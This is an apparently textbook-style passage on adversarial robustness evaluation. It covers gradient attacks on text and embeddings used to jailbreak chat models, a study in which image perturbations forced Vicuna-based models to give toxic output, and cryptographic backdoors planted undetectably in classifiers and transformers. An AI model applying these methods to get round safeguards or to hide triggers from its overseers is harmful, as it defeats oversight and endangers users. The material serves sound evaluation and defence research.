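Mądry and colleagues ran the 2017 restarts on the adversarially trained networks after training, so those results need no such extrapolation. But every run used PGD. The small gains of later attacks on the released networks are better evidence, because those attacks included methods not used in training. This evidence supports PGD training with many steps and random starts, at the values of ε used to train those networks. With fewer steps, a larger ε, another norm or a new training loss, the trainer has to measure the attack's success again.

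## Text inputs and cryptographically hidden inputs

PGD needs inputs that it can change by small amounts in any direction, and images nearly meet this requirement. Pixel brightnesses are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker eventually has to round them, but rounding changes a pixel by at most half a level, which is small when ε is 8 levels. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because there are no intermediate values between one word and another.

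### A step that leads to no word

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the rest of the network computes only with these numbers. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but an attacker who types text can only produce the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary.

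Suppose a vocabulary has three words, each with a two-coordinate embedding, and the attacker may replace one word in a sentence. If the new word has embedding (u, v), the loss is 2 + u + 3v.

| Word | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| film | (0, 0) | 2.0 |
| movie | (1, −0.4) | 1.8 |
| plot | (−2, 1.5) | 4.5 |

The original word is "film". The gradient is (1, 3) everywhere, so an FGSM step of size 1 leads to (1, 1), where the loss is 6. No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is "movie", at a distance of 1.40 compared with 1.41 for "film". The loss for "movie" is lower than for "film". After any step shorter than about 0.97, the nearest word is still "film". The word with the highest loss, "plot", is more than twice as far from (1, 1) as "film" or "movie".

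FGSM solves the image problem exactly when the loss is linear, as it is here, so the failure comes entirely from the rounding. The concept of a local maximum is also not meaningful for text, because no other permitted point lies close to a given text, which makes every text a local maximum by the usual definition. The 2017 finding that local maxima have similar losses therefore has no counterpart for text.

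The gradient can still help an attacker compare words. In the toy example, it predicts the loss of all three words correctly because the loss is linear. In a real model, the loss may curve a lot between one embedding and another. An image attacker can handle curvature by taking shorter steps, but the distance between two words is fixed. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks on tokens typically use gradients only as guidance.

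Trying every word would solve the toy problem immediately, but with 20 positions to fill and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts, too many to try.

### Test problems with known answers

When an attack on a language model fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these cases in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They first ran two automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three language models set up for chat. Each attack could insert 30 tokens into the user's message, and it succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase. When the tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an early model without safety training, and in 61% on LLaMA, but in only 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. GBDA did worse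 on all three.

On their own, these figures suggest that the fine-tuning had made Vicuna fairly robust. To check, Carlini and colleagues adapted a test that researchers also use on image classifiers, in which the tester knows beforehand that a solution exists. They took short passages from Wikipedia, put many token sequences in front of each, and recorded how GPT-2 continued the text. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they drew a million at random.

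They kept the passages that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama", but if the text before the name opens a square bracket, it may close the bracket instead. The attacks then had to find a sequence that produced the rare continuation. About one in a million did, and the brute-force search had already found at least one. The attacks could choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the problem. In further runs they could choose several times as many, which should make the problem easier.

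| Tokens the attack could choose | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The better attack missed nearly 90% of the solutions at the original length and more than two thirds with ten times as many tokens. For comparison, if one sequence in a million works, 100,000 random guesses succeed about 10% of the time. On images, PGD found most of the adversarial examples that exact solvers could find, at least for small ε. Because these text attacks missed most solutions, their failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that the model was robust.

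The test was limited to GPT-2, the only model on which brute force was practical, and to rare continuations that were harmless. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks which fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on models with safety training, since GPT-2 is easier to attack. This is a reasonable argument about the attacks, but it does not show that Vicuna had adversarial texts for them to find.

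Their experiments with images come closer to showing this. Some language models also accept images, which a vision network converts into vectors. The language model processes these vectors alongside the text embeddings, but they need not match any word. The team ran PGD on the pixels for up to 500 steps, with no effective limit on the size of the change, and produced the chosen toxic output every time on all the models they tried. One of these was Mini GPT-4, which contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, though Vicuna had resisted 92% of the ARCA attacks through text.

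The comparison is uneven, because an attacker can adjust many more numbers in an image than in 30 tokens. It still shows that some inputs to Vicuna's later layers lead to the harmful output. Carlini and colleagues conjecture that a better text attack could produce the same behaviour, but there may be no text whose embeddings have the required effect.

### Training on embeddings and activations

A trainer can avoid the problem of discrete tokens by perturbing the embeddings directly. Write e(x) for the embeddings of a text x, and let y be the reply that the model should give, such as a refusal. The objective becomes

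$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, e(x)+\delta, y)\right]$$

The perturbation set is again a ball or a box, so PGD applies as it does to images. Here PGD searches for a perturbation that makes the desired reply less likely. In a variant called latent adversarial training, the trainer adds δ to the activations, the numbers a later layer computes.

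Ciosek and colleagues tested gradient attacks in embedding space on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing safeguards. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Model | FGSM | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 16.5% | 32.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 31.0% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
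| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 39.3% | 41.4% | 49.3% |

As with images, recomputing the gradient after each step helps the attack a lot. Success was still rising between five and ten steps on all three models, so even the ten-step attack probably missed some adversarial inputs. Training with it would use approximate maxima, as image training does.

Calculating gradients for a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Ciosek and colleagues also tried predicting the gradient with a linear formula from the model's internal activations. On Qwen3-4B this produced about twelve times as many FGSM perturbations per second, but the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. The predictions were good enough for one rough step, but ten PGD steps with them succeeded only 3.9% of the time.

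Solving the relaxed problem still may not solve the original problem about text. In the three-word example, suppose the trainer uses a box with ε = 0.5 around "film". The highest loss in the box is 4, at (0.5, 0.5), and PGD finds it easily. But the box contains no other word, and "plot" has a loss of 4.5. If the model errs whenever the loss is above 4.2, changing "film" to "plot" causes an error that even a perfect search of the box would miss.

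A box enlarged to ε = 2 contains all three words, and the highest loss in it is 10. This is a valid upper bound on the loss that any word can cause, but it is more than twice the true maximum. If the model errs only when the loss exceeds 5, the search finds an error that no text can produce. Training the model to remove that error restricts it without making it more secure, and may make it worse at ordinary tasks.

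Success on embeddings therefore proves nothing about text unless the perturbation set contains all the texts that matter and the search is exact. PGD gives only a lower bound on the relaxed maximum, and that bound may be above or below the highest loss on real text. The relation is even less clear for activations, because we have no simple description of which activations texts can produce. Training on such perturbations may still help, since a model that gives the right reply throughout a region also gives it on any text inside. Testing whether it has helped requires attacks on actual text, which work poorly.

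### Why text evaluations are getting harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks and defences has become harder to do well since it moved from image classifiers to language models. An image attack has a loss to maximise and a box to search, but there is no ready-made loss or box for a jailbreak, a text that gets round a model's safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on the texts an attacker may try, because the model should never produce certain outputs whatever the input. The four meanings of "solved" all require a perturbation set and a test for success, so none of them applies until someone chooses both.

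Researchers usually replace the missing loss with something they can measure, such as the probability that the reply begins with particular words. Even then, Rando and colleagues describe optimisation over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random search. Automated attacks with access to the gradients consistently found the worst cases for image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, who use conversation and persuasion in ways that are hard to express as an objective. The comparison they cite is from 2024, so it does not cover newer automated attacks.

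Measuring success also introduces errors. Evaluators often ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as harmful, even when it isn't, and an attacker may be able to fool the judge as well. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge does. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to repeat.

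Some attackers can also change the model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning it. Gradient methods work on weights because they are continuous, but Rando and colleagues point out that the search space often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the input. An evaluator also has more settings to choose and more ways to run a weak attack by mistake.

They place latent adversarial training among the ad hoc defences, whose security nobody can yet quantify in a well-defined way, and add that the first evaluations of some of these defences overestimated their robustness. They accept that robustness may be improving on average, because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. But most models still produce harmful output under some attack, and the inner maximisation concerns the worst case.

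For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower, well-defined problems, and they mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as a possible counterpart of the ℓ∞ box. The brute-force test on GPT-2 is one such problem, with a fixed number of tokens and an exact criterion for success. The attacks of 2023 failed most of this test, so the search is hard even when the problem is well defined.

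### An input locked by a signature

A better algorithm might one day search text well, but cryptography makes it possible to build classifiers on which no efficient algorithm finds the adversarial examples, even though they exist. This hardness is stronger than worst-case NP-hardness, which requires only that some networks are hard to attack, because cryptography relies on problems that are hard almost every time someone generates one.

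The usual tool is a digital signature. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can quickly check whether it is valid. Without the secret key, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new message. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on that assumption.

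Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use signatures to hide adversarial examples in a classifier h. They divide the input into a main part w, a single bit b and a short part σ. The new classifier is

$$\tilde h(w, b, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the label chosen by } b & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, b) \\ h(w, b, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

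Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the two classifiers agree on nearly all of them. Someone with the secret key can take any input, set b to the desired label and replace σ with a valid signature. If the signature is n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits, so every input has an adversarial example close by.

The gradient does not help anyone else find it. Suppose a signature has 256 bits and only one signature is valid for each message. There are then 2^256, or about 10^77, possible signatures. If the network's output depends only on whether the signature is valid, the output is the same for every wrong signature, even one with 255 correct bits. The landscape resembles that of the network built from a formula with a single satisfying assignment.

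A flat loss alone would not stop an attacker who can see inside the network. The network checks a signature in many small steps, so the attacker could define a smoother loss, for example by counting how many steps succeed. Such a loss would help if it revealed partial progress, just as a four-digit lock that clicks at each correct digit can be opened in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. But the security of the signature scheme rules this out too. Backpropagation is efficient, and so is PGD with a reasonable number of steps. If following the gradient of any such loss led to a valid signature, it would be an efficient way to forge signatures, which the scheme prevents.

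A simpler construction in the same paper shows how this differs from ordinary gradient masking. It splits the input coordinates into groups and checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates in each group is odd or even, as specified by a secret pattern. With 50 groups, a random input passes with probability 2^−50, about one in 10^15, and the gradient does not help because each check depends only on signs. PGD therefore fails on this network, but anyone who reads the weights can see the pattern and quickly satisfy it by changing at most one sign per group. With a signature, by contrast, reading the weights reveals only the public key, which does not help to compute a signature.

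### What the theorems assume

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, a backdoor of this kind is possible for every training procedure. No efficient algorithm limited to querying the classifier can tell the backdoored version from the original. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. This guarantee is relative to the original classifier, which may have adversarial examples of its own that remain as easy to find as before. If the training procedure produces a perfectly robust classifier, every input to the backdoored version has an adversarial example, and no efficient algorithm can find any of them without the key.

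Someone who inspects the network in that construction might notice that it checks signatures. A second theorem removes this weakness for a more limited kind of network, which has one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights. Training adjusts only the output weights. The designer draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding one secret vector to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit and therefore the label. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and the training data. This assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids in many dimensions) cannot be solved efficiently, even on a quantum computer.

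The theorem implies that PGD can't find adversarial examples noticeably more often on the altered networks than on honest ones, because its success rate would then distinguish them. So if honest networks have hardly any adversarial examples at a given distance, PGD finds hardly any on the altered networks, even though every input there has one. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the secret vector by subtracting the two, then use it on other inputs.

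In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) had earlier used signatures for the opposite purpose, to protect a classifier. They start from a classifier with error rate α that an attacker can fool by changing a few bits. They change the task so that every input comes with a signature of its contents and the public key for checking it. An error-correcting code protects the key, so an attacker who can make only a limited number of changes cannot replace it. The new classifier rejects an input whose signature is invalid and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer.

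To fool the new classifier, an attacker has to change the contents and forge a matching signature. By the theorem, polynomial-time attackers cannot raise the error above α by more than a negligible amount, even if the number of bits they may change is a fixed fraction of the encoded key's length. An attacker with unlimited time can try all signatures, so it succeeds at least as often as it would against the old classifier and needs to change only a few more bits. The theorem assumes one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, which allow very short signatures. Distance is the number of changed bits, and a rejected input counts as a failed attack.

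Garg and colleagues also construct a two-label task in which the classifier must label every input. The classifier's error is zero without an attack. Efficient attackers can raise it only negligibly, but attackers with unlimited computing power can raise it to one half, the rate of random guessing. The task is artificial because the label depends on whether the input contains a valid signature.

Conversely, a third theorem derives computational hardness from hidden adversarial examples. Suppose that adversarial examples exist noticeably more often than efficient attackers can find them, and that sampling the data, training the classifier and measuring distances are all efficient. Then some NP problems must be hard on average, not only in the worst case. To prove this, one writes "this input has an adversarial example" as a Boolean formula for a random test input. Such formulas are satisfiable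 more often than any efficient algorithm can satisfy them. Combining many of them produces formulas that almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms almost never find one.

### Networks that someone designed

These results may not apply to real networks, because ordinary training is not known to produce anything like them. Garg and colleagues had to attach signatures to the data, and they leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow the same kind of protection. Goldwasser and colleagues plant the adversarial examples on purpose. In the known failures of gradient attacks on trained networks, cryptography was not hiding the adversarial examples, because other fast attacks found them. PGD finds the examples that FGSM misses after catastrophic overfitting, and Square Attack exposed the masking in classifiers trained by reinforcement learning.

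Attacks alone could never reveal a cryptographically hidden adversarial example, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Exact solvers provide better evidence. Tjeng and colleagues used one to determine whether each test image had an adversarial example on a small PGD-trained network. The solver took a feasible amount of time to find the examples that PGD had missed. This suggests that PGD missed them because it got stuck at ordinary local maxima, at least on a network of that size.

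However, a designer could build such a network deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval. The bank could test accuracy and run PGD without detecting the backdoor. The fact that gradient attacks usually succeed on trained networks therefore doesn't show that they will succeed on a network from an untrusted source.

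Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, extend the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They use cryptographic techniques to build backdoors that a defender cannot trigger, even with complete knowledge of the network (full white-box access). In their experiments, the backdoors withstood state-of-the-art removal methods. The researchers claim only that the backdoors can be harder to detect than some earlier designs, not that they are invisible to someone who examines the weights. A defender might therefore notice signs of a backdoor without being able to find an input that triggers it.

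Further training may not remove a planted backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a designer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it computes the same function but the gradient of every loss with respect to its weights is zero. Gradient descent would therefore leave the network unchanged, even in adversarial training with an exact inner maximisation.

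Some defences work without finding the bad input. A client could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, although producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The client could also run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs so that small changes to the input have little effect on the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the changes the designer planned for. Too much noise makes the classifier useless, and a designer who knows how much noise the client will add can plan for larger changes.

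## How to check that a maximisation has succeeded

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, because each adversarial example it finds proves a weakness but it may miss others. If an image counts as vulnerable once any attack succeeds on it, running more attacks can lower this bound but never raise it. The checks that take the least compute involve looking for signs that the attack itself went wrong.

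### Signs of a malfunctioning attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient attack can fail and gives a measurable sign of each.

| Malfunction | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient at the image is zero, or computing it causes an error | Substitute a simpler derivative for the faulty part |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over random variations |
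| Discarded success | An earlier point of the run fooled the network, but the last one did not | Return the best point |
| Unfinished run | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The result fools a simplified copy of the network but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

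Pintor and colleagues found a bookkeeping error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks. The code returned the last point of a run even when an earlier point had fooled the network, so it could discard a successful attack.

Running PGD once more on a few images, with no limit on the perturbation, can show whether it is getting stuck. An attacker can then turn any image into one with a different label, so an adversarial example certainly exists. If PGD can't find one, its failure at small ε doesn't show that the model is robust there. Success is only weak evidence that PGD works at small ε, because an attack can succeed with huge perturbations and still miss adversarial examples there. Measuring accuracy at several values of ε also helps. A larger box contains every smaller one, so if accuracy rises with ε, the attack must have missed adversarial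 examples at the larger ε.

Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that there are none.

### What the loss curve shows

If the loss is still rising when the attack stops, the attack needs more steps. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, list stopping too early as one of three common reasons why measured accuracy is too high. They trained a CIFAR10 network with increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its accuracy after five steps of PGD was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without weight decay. After 100 steps its accuracy was below 0.1%, so the apparent benefit of weight decay came from stopping the attack early.

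A flat curve is harder to interpret, because PGD with a fixed step size can level off before reaching a peak. Even a FOSC of zero does not show that the peak is the highest one.

The shape of the curve is also a poor guide to robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. One network was adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.2. Under attack at ε = 0.1, their average final losses differed by only 0.052, which is unsurprising because their accuracies under that attack were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule contrasts the similar losses with accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but those come from attacks at ε = 0.2.

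The gradient directions differed much more. At the start of the attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 on the first network and 0.20 on the second, although the second was slightly more accurate under attack. Low alignment is therefore a reason to try other attacks, but not proof of gradient masking. Durgule attacked only with PGD, so misleading gradients could still explain some of the second network's accuracy.

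Durgule learned more by recording the step at which the network first misclassifies each image. If many of these first errors occur in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably make the network misclassify more images.

### Restarts and step sizes

The results of past restarts suggest whether more are worthwhile. Suppose that on 8 images exactly one of 20 restarts succeeded. The Good-Turing estimate is then 8/20, so another restart would be expected to succeed on about 0.4 new images. Peaks with tiny basins contribute almost nothing to this number, so a low estimate doesn't rule them out.

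Choosing better starting points can take less computation than trying more of them. Lee and Chandrakasan compute the gradient at the image and at a nearby random point, and use the difference to find a direction in which the gradient changes quickly. They then start PGD in that direction. On the network with strong weight decay, this reduced accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82% with the same total of five gradient computations. A related method reduced it to 3.60%.

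The step size may also cause the maximisation to fail. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that a sign step is a gradient step that divides each coordinate's slope by its absolute value. The steps therefore never shrink, and the method may not converge even on convex problems. Their alternative scales the steps using past gradients, but their convergence proof covers only convex problems.

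Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's variant of PGD, shortens its steps when progress is too slow. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the box. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the last review left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

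On 43 networks with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32. It reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best single fixed-step version. On most of the other 11 networks, a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search, so its success on a network suggests that the gradients there are misleading.

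### Changing the loss

These checks don't help much if the loss has no usable gradient. Suppose the true label has a score of 5 and two wrong labels have scores of 3 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.14. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the loss falls to about 10^−87, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient also becomes zero, so even PGD with sign steps doesn't move.

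Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z_y is the true label's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

In the example, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when a wrong label has the largest logit.

Lee and Chandrakasan found near-zero losses in many ordinarily trained networks, not only in published defences. They corrected for this by aiming the attack at the second most likely label. On one CIFAR10 network, the correction reduced accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% at ε = 4/255.

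Such errors can distort comparisons between networks. Under ordinary PGD, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 points more robust, but after correction the difference was 0.41 points.

The remaining problem Lee and Chandrakasan identify comes from units that switch on or off during a step. They replace these units with smooth approximations when computing gradients, but test the result on the original network. For PGD, the replacement usually changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

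They then applied their corrections to four networks trained to be provably robust, and compared the results with bounds from mixed-integer verification.

| Data and ε | Accuracy under PGD | After corrections | Verified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 54.96% | 54.09% | 52.40% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40% |

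The corrections lowered measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points, but it remained at least 0.46 points above the verified bound. In the first row, the bound is the exact robust accuracy, so even the corrected attack missed adversarial examples for 1.69% of the test images. On a PGD-trained CIFAR10 network, the corrections lowered accuracy only from 65.58% to 64.82%, which suggests that these problems inflate its measured robustness very little.

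### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines several of these checks, with fixed settings so that nobody has to tune them for each network. Croce and Hein chose four attacks that tend to fail on different networks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps. This is the most widely used loss, and it worked best on networks that make random choices when classifying.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims at one wrong label at a time, for nine labels. Rescaling the scores does not affect it.
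- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong labels. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and it can work on some networks with masked gradients.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries. It needs no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table shows why one attack is not enough, using three defences on CIFAR10 (Atzmon et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al.) and one on MNIST (Jang et al.).

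| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Jang | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% | 94.61% |

A good gradient attack normally does better than a gradient-free one, so if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does best, this suggests that the gradient attacks are not maximising the loss well. This happens on Xiao's network, whose output jumps as the input changes, making its gradients unreliable.

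Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, including eight where it was more than 30. For the remaining network, the accuracy AutoAttack found was 0.03 points higher than that found by an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

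They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. On Xiao's network, a longer Square Attack with ten restarts reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard lists the best known accuracy for each defence alongside the AutoAttack result, to account for stronger attacks. AutoAttack remains a common reference. Zou and colleagues used two of its components in 2026, and Durgule suggests it as a stronger test than PGD alone.

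### Planting an adversarial example

Another check is to run the attack on a network that is certain to have an adversarial example, as Carlini and colleagues did with text on GPT-2. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues did this for image classifiers by changing only the last layer (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022).

One test checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. For each test image, it draws random points well inside the perturbation set and others on the set's boundary. It then trains a new last layer to give one label to the image and the inner points, and another label to the boundary points. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every boundary point is an adversarial example. The original attack is then run on the modified network and must succeed on at least 95% of images. The test also tries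 about as many random points as the attack uses queries. If these random guesses do nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy.

The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 defences, all of which had overestimated robustness. The original attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues found only 4% of the planted examples. The evaluation code had left batch normalisation updating, which changed the network during the attack. With this fixed and PGD increased from 20 to 75 steps, the attack found all the planted examples, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

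Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack moved images away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test missed this error because the modified network classifies every starting image correctly, which makes the two labels the same.

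An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also scored below 95%, including two from AutoAttack's collection. Zimmermann and colleagues treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. The new last layer changes the loss, which may make the planted examples easier to find than those of the original network.

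### Exact answers for some images

When an exact solver is too slow for the whole test set, the tester can run it on a random sample of the images that survived the attacks. If it proves that all 100 images in a sample are robust, then with 95% confidence at most about 3% of the surviving images are vulnerable, since 0.97^100 is about 5%. Images where the solver times out must count as unknown. A smaller network may be easier to verify completely, but its results may not carry over to the larger one.

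Even a proof of robustness can be wrong because of rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, adjust an image's brightness until the solver only just certifies it as robust. They then find the permitted point closest to misclassification and add random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 per pixel until rounding errors change the label. Few ordinary test images are likely to be this close to the threshold, so the effect on estimated accuracy is probably small, but rounding errors matter more when an attacker can choose the image.

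### A worked example

Suppose a small ten-label network has 60% accuracy on 1,000 test images under one 20-step PGD run with cross-entropy loss. The tester applies the checks in turn and keeps every adversarial example that any of them finds.

| Check | Images left | Result and reading |
|---|---|---|
| One PGD run | 600 | The last 10 steps produced 6% of the rise in loss, so the run was unfinished |
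| No limit on the perturbation, 100 images | 600 | The attack always succeeds, so it has not hit a dead end |
| 100 steps | 585 | The loss curve is flat, though possibly below a peak |
| 20 restarts | 575 | Another restart would add about 0.4 images |
| Auto-PGD | 570 | The fixed steps were slightly too coarse |
| DLR, nine wrong labels | 480 | Cross-entropy was misleading the attack |
| Square Attack | 478 | It leaves 560 on its own, so gradients are useful |
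| Planted examples | 478 | The DLR attack finds 98%, random guessing 15% |
| Exact solver, 100 random survivors | 474 | 4 are vulnerable, 88 robust and 8 undecided |

Before the tester switched from cross-entropy to DLR, the curve was flat and restarts broke few additional images, so 57% looked close to the true robust accuracy. Those results applied only to cross-entropy, so the tester should repeat both checks with DLR. If Square Attack alone had left 450 images correctly classified, fewer than all the gradient attacks combined had left, the gradients would still be misleading and the tester would need a different attack.

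The adversarial examples prove that robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is at most 47.4%. In the solver's sample, between 4% and 12% of the surviving images are vulnerable, depending on the undecided ones. If the same range holds for all 478 survivors, robust accuracy is between 42.1% and 45.9%, before allowing for sampling error. If the network were too large for the solver, the tester would know only that robust accuracy is at most 47.8%.
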